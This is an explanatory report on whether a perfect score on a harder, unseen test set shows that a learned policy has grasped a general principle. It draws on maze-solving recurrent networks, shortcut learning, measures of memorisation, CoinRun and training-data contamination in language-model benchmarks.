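# Does a perfect score on a harder, unseen test set show that a policy has learned a general principle?

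## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Machine learning produces systems by training them on examples rather than programming each step by hand. Generalisation is correct performance on problems that were not among those examples. Researchers usually measure it by setting some problems aside, training on the rest, and counting how many of the reserved problems the system gets right. Some also make the test problems harder than the training problems. For instance, they train on small mazes and test on large ones, and at least one network has solved mazes far larger than any in its training. This report asks whether a perfect score on such a test shows that the system has learned the general principle behind the problems and will keep working elsewhere.

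### Policies, test sets and distributions

A policy is a learned mapping from what a system observes to what it does or answers. The term is standard in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, but it also fits an image classifier, which maps a picture to a label, and a language model, which maps a prompt to text. The training set is the collection of problems used to train the policy. The held-out test set is a separate collection that the developers use only to measure performance.

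A distribution is the process that generates problems and the probability it gives to each kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when the average error on a test set is a fair estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over everything the distribution could produce. The test problems must be independent of the policy, so it can't have been trained on them. There must also be enough problems, each drawn separately at random from the same distribution. Meeting these conditions makes the estimate fair only for the distribution the problems were drawn from.

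A problem is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution the policy trained on, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Any difference between the training distribution and the one the policy meets in testing or use is a distribution shift, and a harder test set is one kind of shift. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides binary strings of 16 to 512 digits, mazes of several sizes, and chess puzzles with ratings based on human players' attempts. Each collection has a difficulty axis, a measurable property along which the problems get harder, so a researcher can train on easy problems and test on harder ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning in language models, also treats problems above the training range of difficulty as out-of-distribution.

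The two labels are coarse. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise forks with three to five tines. A six-tined fork differs from the training examples in one respect. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table, differs in several, and the network is much more likely to get it wrong. Both forks are out-of-distribution, so the label alone doesn't show how demanding a test was.

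### Contexts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning formalizes this as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes one environment: its states, the actions available to the policy, how each action changes the state, and the rewards. The contextual version describes a family of environments, and a context $c$ specifies one member. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the context to a level seed, the number a program uses to generate a particular game level. The context can also be a list of physical settings such as gravity and friction, as in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025). It stays fixed within an episode and determines everything about the environment except the available actions.

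Write $p(c)$ for the probability of each context and $R(\pi, c)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in the environment with context $c$. The policy's score over the family is

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\,[R(\pi, c)].$$

Training draws on one set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and the test score is the same average over another set, $C_{\text{test}}$, with no further learning. The standard procedure in Procgen, a widely used suite of generated games, is to train on 200 fixed seeds and test on the full range. Testing on new levels matters because a system can master ten levels of a game and still fail badly on the eleventh. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues pointed this out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), when most researchers in the field still tested on the training levels.

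The generalisation gap is the difference between the training score and the test score. A policy that solves everything in both sets has a gap of zero, but a policy that acts at random in both also has a gap of roughly zero. Kirk and colleagues add that when the two sets come from different distributions, one may be easier than the other, so a zero gap need not mean perfect generalisation.

The same setup applies to other settings with little change. For a policy that recommends medical treatment, each patient is a context. For a self-driving car, the context includes the town, the weather and the road surface. A supervised network, which learns from labelled examples, is given new images instead of new levels, and a language model is given new prompts. In every case, someone has seen the system succeed on a finite set of test problems and wants to know how well it will do on others.

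### The argument from a perfect score

Written out in steps, the inference is this:

1. The test problems were unseen.
2. They were harder than the training problems.
3. The policy got all of them right.
4. So it has learned the general principle.
5. So it will be robust.

The general principle is the intended rule, which gives the right answer on every problem in a stated domain. A policy is robust if it still performs correctly under a stated set of changes to its inputs or surroundings.

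Steps 1 to 3 describe one test, and even they can be hard to establish. Image models now train on such large web collections that high scores on older out-of-distribution tests may mean only that the training data included the test distortions, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C*.

The two conclusions go beyond what the test measured. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat such steps as separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Inferring performance on other benchmarks from performance on one benchmark (a standard public test) requires evidence that performance holds up across related problems and distributions. Inferring performance on the task a benchmark stands for requires that the benchmark capture the essential aspects of that task. As Reynolds (2026) argues about AI evaluation in general in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, evidence for each step does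 not automatically add up to evidence for the whole. If a policy has learned the principle for mazes presented as clean diagrams, that gives little reason to expect success on blurred photographs of mazes, so robustness in step 5 needs its own support even where step 4 is true.

People still find the argument persuasive, partly for good reasons. Correct answers to unseen problems are evidence against the most familiar rival explanation, that the policy has stored its answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the five numbers 0 to 4, there are 25 possible sums. A table of a few of them contains nothing about a missing one such as 2 + 4, whereas the rule gives 1. A policy that fills in the missing sums correctly must be using something other than the table.

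Harder tests have also exposed failures that ordinary tests miss, so it is reasonable to be impressed by a policy that does well on one. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. One read the whole written trace of the calculation so far, and the other read only the current subproblem. Both scored at least 99.6% on held-out problems no longer than those in training. The model that read the whole trace fell to 79.0% on traces up to a quarter longer and to 24.5% on the next band of lengths, and it never exceeded 15% beyond one and a half times the training length. The model that read only the subproblem stayed above 92% up to five times the training length. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes a similar divide in modular arithmetic, where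 no run trained on inputs of up to 10 symbols generalized to much longer ones, but every run trained on up to 20 symbols did.

A weaker reason is that people tend to judge machines as they judge each other. A student who solves harder problems than those in the textbook has usually understood the subject. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "same strategy assumption" for the corresponding belief about machines, that human-like performance must come from a human-like method. Reporting habits reinforce this belief. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), researchers often take a language model's good result on a mathematics benchmark to show a general ability to reason mathematically.

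### Memorisation, shortcut and principle

A policy could get a perfect score without having memorised the answers or learned the principle, as a small invented example can show. Much of the argument's force comes from the unstated assumption that one of those two explanations must be true.

A policy controls a figure in a corridor and must bring it to the exit. The training corridors are 5 to 10 cells long. The exit is always the cell at the right-hand end, and the figure may start in any other cell, which makes 39 different levels. The test corridors are 50 cells long, again with the exit at the right-hand end, which makes 49 levels, all unseen and all requiring a longer corridor than any in training. Three policies could come out of this training:

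| What the policy does | 39 training levels | 49 longer test levels | A 5-cell corridor with the exit on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored route for each training level | All solved | No stored route | No stored route |
| Always moves right | All solved | All solved | Fails |
| Finds the exit and moves towards it | All solved | All solved | Solved |

The policy with stored routes relies on memorisation, which means it gets a problem right only because that problem, or a near copy, was in the training data, so it fails the test. Moving towards the exit is the intended principle. Always moving right is a shortcut, a rule other than the principle that still gives right answers on the training problems and many others. It gets a perfect score on the longer corridors without using the position of the exit.

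A separating input is a problem on which two candidate rules give different answers, so it can show whether a policy has learned the shortcut or the principle. Here, moving the exit away from the right creates one, even in a corridor of five cells, the shortest length used in training. Lengthening the corridor to a thousand cells does not, if the exit stays on the right. Reynolds makes the same point about benchmarks, where more items produced by the same narrow recipe may not separate any of the rival descriptions of what a system can do.

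Trained networks do learn rules of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location fit those pictures equally well. The network used location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

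Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes in-distribution tests and fails out-of-distribution ones. That definition needs care when the test is merely harder. In the corridor example, always moving right still works in longer corridors, which are out-of-distribution, but fails under a different shift. Yang and colleagues instead define a shortcut as a simpler rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input, which leaves open where it will fail. One of their illustrations uses diagrams of points joined in rings, with two points marked. In the positive examples the marked points sit exactly opposite each other on one ring, and in the negative examples they lie on two separate rings. The intended rule checks whether the points are opposite each other, but a simpler rule that checks whether they are connected gives the same answers. Larger rings arranged in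 the same two ways would make the intended calculation longer without making the simpler rule less accurate. The simpler rule would fail on two connected points that are not opposite each other, on any ring large enough to contain such a pair.

In such cases the problem is in the data, and a more powerful network does not fix it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of news articles used to train fake-news detectors. No publisher in the collection has both true and false articles, so a detector that relies on the publisher's style does at least as well on it as one that relies on truth. A large pretrained language model ranked the articles almost perfectly. When style was no longer a reliable clue, the model's average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as that of a much simpler model.

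### Relying on a policy

Someone deciding whether to use a policy cares how it will handle problems that are not in the test. If every corridor in a building has its exit on the right, a policy that always moves right does as well there as one that has learned the principle of moving toward the exit. The shortcut fails at the first corridor with an exit on the left, and nobody could have predicted that from its earlier perfect record.

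The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the world. Geirhos and colleagues describe an example from medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia successfully in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on more scans from the original hospitals would not have revealed the fault, because those scans would have had the same marks.

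## A network that solved far larger mazes than it was trained on

DT-Net is a neural network that solves mazes. Its developers trained it only on mazes of 9 by 9 cells. Other researchers later gave it 900 larger mazes, up to 99 by 99 cells, and it solved them all. When they changed two features of the mazes other than size, it often failed, even on mazes no larger than those in its training.

### How a network can run for longer

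An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation on every problem of a given size. A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly, starting each repetition from the result of the last. After training, a user can run it for more repetitions on a larger problem without changing its learned weights.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 9 by 9 mazes and tested them on 13 by 13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes when run for the same number, and more than 70% when run for five more. The researchers asked whether learned models can behave like classical algorithms, and said they had no definitive answer. They also saw a correct answer become wrong after a few more repetitions. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in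 *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this problem "overthinking" and built DT-Net to avoid it.

DT-Net receives a maze as a picture, with black walls, white passages and coloured squares for the start and the end. It must mark every pixel as on or off the path between them. If $x$ is the picture, the network computes

$$\phi_0 = p(x), \qquad \phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}, x), \qquad \text{answer} = h(\phi_m).$$

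The layer $p$ turns the picture into a grid that holds a list of numbers, called features, for each pixel. The block $r$ updates the whole grid, and after $m$ repetitions the layers in $h$ classify each pixel as on or off the path. Because each layer combines a pixel's features only with those of nearby pixels, the same weights work on a picture of any size, but information travels only a short distance in each repetition. A large maze therefore needs many repetitions, and training used at most 30.

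Two features of the design prevent overthinking. The first, which Bansal and colleagues call "recall", feeds the original picture $x$ into every update, so the network always has access to the maze it is solving. The second is a training method. They ran the network for a random number of repetitions, then trained it to reach the solution from that result in a random number of further repetitions. This discourages behaviour tied to a particular repetition, such as a step that happens only on the fifth.

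### What Bansal and colleagues found

Networks of this design solved 97.3% of 59 by 59 mazes on average. Recurrent networks without recall and ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers solved none. The new design also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 cells. Of the 26 failed answers, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also showed one solved maze of 801 by 801 cells, which took 20,000 repetitions.

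They concluded that the network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm", and that some of their networks appeared able to solve problems of any size. They supported this with tests of the computation itself. On 13 by 13 mazes, they added random noise to the features, replaced them with zeros, or swapped in features from a different maze. The networks with recall recovered and solved the input maze. The changes in the features also shrank from one repetition to the next, which suggested that the networks were settling on a fixed point, a state that further repetitions don't change.

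These tests showed that the method still worked on larger mazes and despite internal disturbance. But they all used the same kind of maze as the training set, so they did not show whether it would work on a different kind.

### Changing the start and adding loops

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that all 50,000 training mazes shared two properties. None contained a loop, so there was exactly one route between any two points. The start was also always at a dead end, with only one open cell next to it. This second property was easy to miss because Schwarzschild and colleagues, in their description of the dataset, say only that the start and end are placed at random.

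Knutson and colleagues first repeated the size test on DT-Net, the best trained network from the 2022 study. They used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99, all without loops and all starting at a dead end. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every maze. The failure rate at each size could still be a few per cent, since only 100 mazes were tested, but the score was perfect on unseen and much harder problems. The larger mazes could not have been in the training data, because every training maze was 9 by 9.

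When the start could fall anywhere in the maze, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes dropped from 1.00 to 0.72. Some of the randomly placed starts were still dead ends, so the failure rate on the others must have been higher than the 28% average. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of open cells next to the start increased. The mistakes were often in the start cell or right beside it, though in some mazes large parts of the path were missing.

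The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so the fault had little to do with size, and no test that varied only the size could have exposed it. A 9 by 9 maze is a separating input if it starts in the middle of a passage, but even an 801 by 801 maze is not if it starts at a dead end.

Knutson and colleagues also tested mazes with loops, which they made by taking a loop-free maze and opening each remaining wall between neighbouring positions with probability $p$. They counted an answer as correct if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length. DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as $p$ rose above zero, and running it for more than 30 repetitions made no difference.

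They ran the same tests on PI-Net, a network that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2022. PI-Net has the same number of weights as DT-Net, but it is an implicit network, which means it has no set number of repetitions. A separate procedure searches for a fixed point of the block, and the network computes its answer from that point. PI-Net was close to perfect on the smaller mazes and got worse beyond 59 by 59. Its success on the smaller mazes depended on a setting that controls how much the search procedure stores in memory. At what appears to have been the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 by 49 maze.

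When the start could be anywhere, though, PI-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell only to 0.94. The network that did better on large mazes therefore did worse on unfamiliar starts, although two networks are too few to establish a pattern. Both did almost equally badly on mazes with loops.

### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers on looped mazes still contained the loops. A classical method called dead-end filling would also leave them in, which gave Knutson and colleagues a clue to what the network had learned.

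A dead end is an open cell with only one open neighbour. The method repeatedly fills in every dead end except the start and the goal. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) says that filling in a dead end preserves the solution and can turn the cell's neighbour into a new dead end. When no other dead ends remain, the cells still open are the solution.

In the small maze below, `S` is the start, `G` the goal, `#` a wall, `.` an open cell and `x` a filled one.

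```
Maze         Step 1       Step 2       Step 4

S # . . .    S # . . x    S # . x x    S # x x x
. # . # #    . # . # #    . # . # #    . # x # #
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
. # # # .    . # # # .    . # # # .    x # # # .
. . . # G    . . x # G    . x x # G    x x x # G
```

The maze starts with two dead ends, one in the top right corner and one at the bottom. Each step fills one more cell of each side passage, and after four steps only the route from `S` to `G` is left. Whether a cell is filled depends only on its neighbours, so the rule needs no map of the whole maze and suits a network whose layers work on small neighbourhoods. A larger maze with longer side passages takes more steps.

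Now open the wall in the second row, at the far right. The top passage becomes part of a loop:

```
S # . . .
. # . # .
. . . . .
x # # # .
x x x # G
```

Every cell in the loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never fills any of them. It stops with two routes still open, and more steps change nothing. A loop off the path also stays unfilled.

We can use this to calculate how quickly dead-end filling should fail as $p$ rises. A 9 by 9 maze in this dataset is built on a 5 by 5 grid of positions, and a loop-free maze on that grid has 16 walls that could be opened. Opening any of them creates a loop, so the chance that a maze has no loop and dead-end filling solves it is $(1-p)^{16}$. At $p = 0.1$ that is about 19%. Larger mazes have more of these walls, so the method should fail at lower values of $p$.

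The method still leaves the correct route when the start moves instead. If `S` is in the leftmost cell of the middle row, it has three open neighbours, and the method fills the passages above and below it.

Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two matched on 98.8% of them, including mazes where dead-end filling gives a wrong answer. Those shared errors are the most informative part of the comparison, because any correct solver would agree with dead-end filling on loop-free mazes, but one that found shortest paths would disagree with it on mazes with loops.

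PI-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling far less often, because it tended to leave out stretches of the cells that dead-end filling keeps. The two outputs looked similar by eye, and Knutson and colleagues think PI-Net learned a rougher version of the same method.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about research done at FAR AI in 2023, reports an independent experiment that led to a similar conclusion. It describes retraining the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9 by 9 mazes and plotting its output at each repetition on a 33 by 33 maze. Dead ends turned negative first, and the negative values spread back along the passages. At each junction, the spread appeared to pause until all but one of the branches had been decided. Its author inferred this procedure from the plots and only later learned that it already had a name. The post describes only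 one maze, so it supports the identification but doesn't show how widely it holds.

### What DT-Net could have learned

The results can be compared with two known methods. Breadth-first search explores outward from the start one step at a time and finds a shortest path in any maze that has one.

| | Larger mazes, no loops, dead-end start | No loops, start anywhere | Mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
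| Breadth-first search | All solved | All solved | All solved |
| Dead-end filling | All solved | All solved | Leaves the loops in |
| DT-Net | All solved, up to 99 by 99 | 72% solved at 9 by 9 | Usually leaves the loops in |

DT-Net learned something close to dead-end filling, but its method also depends on the start having one neighbour. It can fail on other starts that dead-end filling handles, and nobody has written down a precise rule that reproduces those failures. It also fails when there are loops, so it did not learn a general method for finding shortest paths in mazes.

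One could object that the test with loops was unfair. In a loop-free maze, the shortest path consists of exactly the cells left after dead-end filling, so the training examples could not show whether the developers wanted the network to find the shortest path or fill dead ends. Knutson and colleagues call the failure on loops "perhaps unsurprising" and list the question of which changes are reasonable to test as a limitation of their study.

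The objection is much weaker for the start. A loop-free maze has one correct path wherever the start is, so the intended answer is clear. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the path is also the same in both directions, and a general method should not need a dead end at one end of it. The drop to 0.72 is therefore stronger evidence that the network had not learned the principle than the steeper drop with loops.

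Knutson and colleagues answer "Partially" to the question of whether such networks learn an algorithm for solving mazes. They require the algorithm to be correct, interpretable and able to scale to harder problems, a definition that not everyone would adopt. They report that DT-Net approximately learned dead-end filling, and that they found no clear evidence of an algorithm in the many other networks they trained. They also suggest that the failures may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. On this view, DT-Net competently removes dead ends when it should be finding a shortest path. That fits the failures on looped mazes well but doesn't explain the failures with other starts, where removing dead ends would have worked.

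Their study also weakens the explanation that Bansal and colleagues offered for the network's success. Knutson and colleagues tracked DT-Net's features after 3,000 repetitions, on 100 mazes at each of several sizes. In most cases the features never settled but alternated between two states, and the answer was still correct. PI-Net settled on a fixed point every time, yet it got some of the large mazes wrong.

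### Adding loops to the training data

If DT-Net couldn't learn from its training mazes what to do with a loop, adding loops to those mazes might help. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9 by 9 mazes with different values of $p$. They did the same with IT-Net, a simpler implicit network they used because PI-Net's training code was hard to adapt. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and $p$.

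Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net, even though it puts a loop in only about 15% of 9 by 9 mazes. Knutson and colleagues think the network may have switched to a different kind of method, one that can handle loops.

The copy of DT-Net trained on mazes without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, as the original had. The copies trained on mazes with loops did better over the whole range of tests but lost accuracy as the mazes grew. The researchers could not identify any method that matched these copies' answers. The only clear pattern was that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

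Knutson and colleagues wonder whether networks of this kind learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. The original DT-Net is consistent with that idea, since dead-end filling is simple and fits loop-free mazes. The networks retrained on more varied data are harder to reconcile with it. They stopped using dead-end filling, but there is no sign that they learned breadth-first search, which is also simple and would have fitted the mazes with loops.

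### Maze solvers since DT-Net

In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the released DT-Net and froze each pixel's features as soon as its answer became correct. The network then solved none of 32 mazes. When they froze each pixel four repetitions later, it solved all of them. In textbook dead-end filling, a filled cell is finished, so freezing it would do no harm. DT-Net's pixels evidently need further computation after their answers become correct. The network may be carrying out a slower form of dead-end filling, but matching outputs do not show that the steps match.

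Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, built a maze solver with only 18 learned weights. It trained in 0.13 seconds and solved every maze in a test set of 30 by 30 mazes with one route each. With so few weights, the researchers could see directly that its method was dead-end pruning. An extended version solved nearly all of Maze-Hard, a collection in which many mazes have several routes. Hoover and colleagues caution that high accuracy on puzzles this easy is weak evidence of how well a model will perform on harder tasks. Their result also shows that a system can get a perfect score on loop-free mazes after learning very little.

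A newer, much smaller network is more accurate than DT-Net on very large mazes. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained it on 9 by 9 mazes from the same dataset. The network is a grid of identical cells that each read only their immediate neighbours. Its accuracy was 100% at both 59 by 59 and 201 by 201, compared with the 97.3% and 74% they list for DT-Net. It also recovered when they erased parts of its working state. They say it learned a "seemingly exact" algorithm, in which activity spreads along the passages and then retreats from the dead ends.

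But the test mazes differed from the training mazes only in size. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a separate network for mazes with several routes. The exact-algorithm claim therefore rests on much the same kind of evidence as the claim for DT-Net did in 2022. Testing on a few hundred 9 by 9 mazes with freely placed starts would be an easy way to check the exact-algorithm claim.

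## Memorisation, and what an unseen test set rules out

DT-Net had certainly not seen the larger mazes before, but in most tests we can't be sure that the problems are new to the model. A language model may have trained on a large part of the public web, including pages that contain the test problems, reworded versions of them, or their solutions. A perfect score is evidence against memorisation only if the problems were unseen, which is hard to establish.

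### Defining memorisation

The simplest memoriser is a lookup table, a list of problems and their answers. It can answer only the problems on that list, like the policy with stored routes in the corridor example.

Nobody can read such a list off a network's weights, so researchers define memorisation by an experiment. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares networks that trained on an example $x$ with networks that did not:

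$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[L(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[L(A(S'), x)].$$

$S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the data, $A(S)$ is the network produced by training on $S$, and $L$ is its accuracy on $x$. Suppose someone trains 20 networks on random halves of a collection of sums, and one sum is in ten of the halves. If all ten networks trained on that sum answer it correctly, and so do nine of the other ten, its score is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The score is low because most networks get the sum right without training on it. Now suppose the collection lists a wrong answer for another sum, and accuracy is measured against the listed answer. If all ten networks trained on that sum give the listed answer and none of the others do, its score is 1.0.

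A clean held-out test estimates the second average in the formula. If networks that never saw $x$ always get it right, the memorisation score can't be above zero. A perfect test score on unseen problems is therefore good evidence against memorisation in this sense, provided that near copies count as seen. Removing one of four copies of a problem from the data makes almost no difference to a network's accuracy, so the formula would give a memorised problem a low score. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) deals with this by treating a text as part of the training data if anything in the data lies within a set distance of it, measured for example by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

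The experiment also takes a lot of compute. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain a small network 50 times to score 50 passages. A common test that takes less compute gives a language model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. That test does not distinguish memorised passages from predictable ones. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also measured how likely the model was to produce the same ending after unrelated openings. By this measure, between 55% and 90% of the passages that would count as memorised under the completion test were just common text.

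Two other ways of using stored material are harder to classify. One is near-neighbour retrieval, in which the policy finds the most similar problem it has stored and gives that problem's answer, perhaps with an adjustment. This works well when similar problems have similar answers, but badly in mazes, where opening a single wall can change the whole route.

A policy can also recombine fragments it has memorised. Suppose it has stored the 100 sums of two single digits and adds longer numbers column by column. It gets 1234 + 4321 right without having seen it, but gets 1238 + 4325 wrong because the last column needs a carry. If it has also learned how to carry, its stored sums and its way of combining them amount to the principle of addition. A perfect score on an unseen test set rules out a lookup table, but it rules out retrieval only if the test problems are far enough from the stored ones,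 and it may not rule out recombination at all.

### Memorising and following a rule at once

A network can memorise some answers and calculate others. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. One example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. No rule of addition produces these answers, so a network has to memorise them.

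By the end of training, the network gave nearly all of the wrong answers it had seen and was nearly always right on new sums. (Du and colleagues scored the first digit of each answer, which they had found was critical to the rest.) It had learned to add before it learned the wrong answers. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answers even to the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to give the wrong ones only after step 5,000. Even then, the researchers could recover the correct first digit from a middle layer for about half of the mislabelled sums, so the network seemed to compute the right answer and then override it.

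The network gets about 2,000 of the 16 million possible sums wrong. All of these are training problems, which a held-out test excludes by design, so the network can still score perfectly on unseen sums.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) compared memorisation and rule learning in the same networks. The networks learned to fill in a table that uses a fixed rule to score how well two short strings of letters match. After each table the researchers added four random binary digits, which a network could only memorise. With few training examples, accuracy on the tables and on the random digits rose at similar speeds, and accuracy on new tables stayed low. With many examples, the networks learned the tables well before they memorised the much shorter strings of random digits. Each added example had brought more digits to memorise, while the same rule still applied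 to every table.

### Memorised levels in CoinRun

The same effect of data size appears in CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2018. A character must avoid obstacles and reach a coin at the far right of the level. Each level has its own seed, so the researchers could choose exactly how many levels a policy trained on. They tested each policy on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two networks, a small one and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

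| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

A policy with a fixed set of levels trained on each one thousands to millions of times, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn them individually. With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of the new ones. The difference of 33 percentage points roughly measures how much of their training score depended on those particular levels. It doesn't measure memorisation alone, because a policy may also learn a rule that happens to suit those 100 levels and few others.

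The networks trained on 100 levels still did fairly well on new ones. A policy that relies heavily on memory can do well on an unseen test if many of the test problems are easy.

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the game. In a second environment with random mazes, IMPALA-CNN with a memory component solved 99.19% of 16,000 training mazes but only 87.49% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 mazes. So no fixed number of training problems is enough to rule out memorisation. Closing the gap also doesn't show which rule the policy has learned instead of memorising, because the coin is on the right in the test levels too.

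### Copies, paraphrases and equivalent problems

Researchers control the generator that makes game levels, but for a language model, someone has to search the training data for the test problems. The search for exact copies usually looks for long strings that occur in both, such as 50 characters or 13 words in a row. Even this simple check can miss a whole dataset. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. One part of it contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

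String matching cannot find a test problem that appears in the training data in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, the exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does this with different variable names and a different technique.

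To find such pairs, they converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its pretraining data. Every exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

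The language model missed 30.4% of one class of CodeForces duplicates that the researchers had labelled by hand, so the true share is probably higher. The definition also becomes less useful for elementary problems. Any large collection of Python code will contain a program that flattens a list, just as any arithmetic textbook will cover carrying. At that level, it may be impossible to find problems that are unseen for a model with ordinary training in the subject.

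To test how much duplicates matter, the researchers also trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by as much on the other half, for which the model had seen no duplicates. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, though it was already close to chance. In a more realistic test, they mixed in four copies of each duplicated problem per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than models trained on clean data.

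A developer who finds duplicates of half a benchmark in the training data therefore cannot simply report the score on the other half. The model's gain on that other half is not memorisation, because it extends to new problems, but it may not extend to problems of a different kind. This pattern did not hold for every benchmark. Duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles brought almost no benefit, and duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised the score on a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

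### When the training data is secret

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to test the model instead. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut mathematics problems short and asked models to continue them. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases. It correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, which mathematical skill alone would not normally allow. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0.0% and 2.0%.

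The contamination had already misled other researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen models became better at mathematics after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is right. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and on these only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve what it had memorised.

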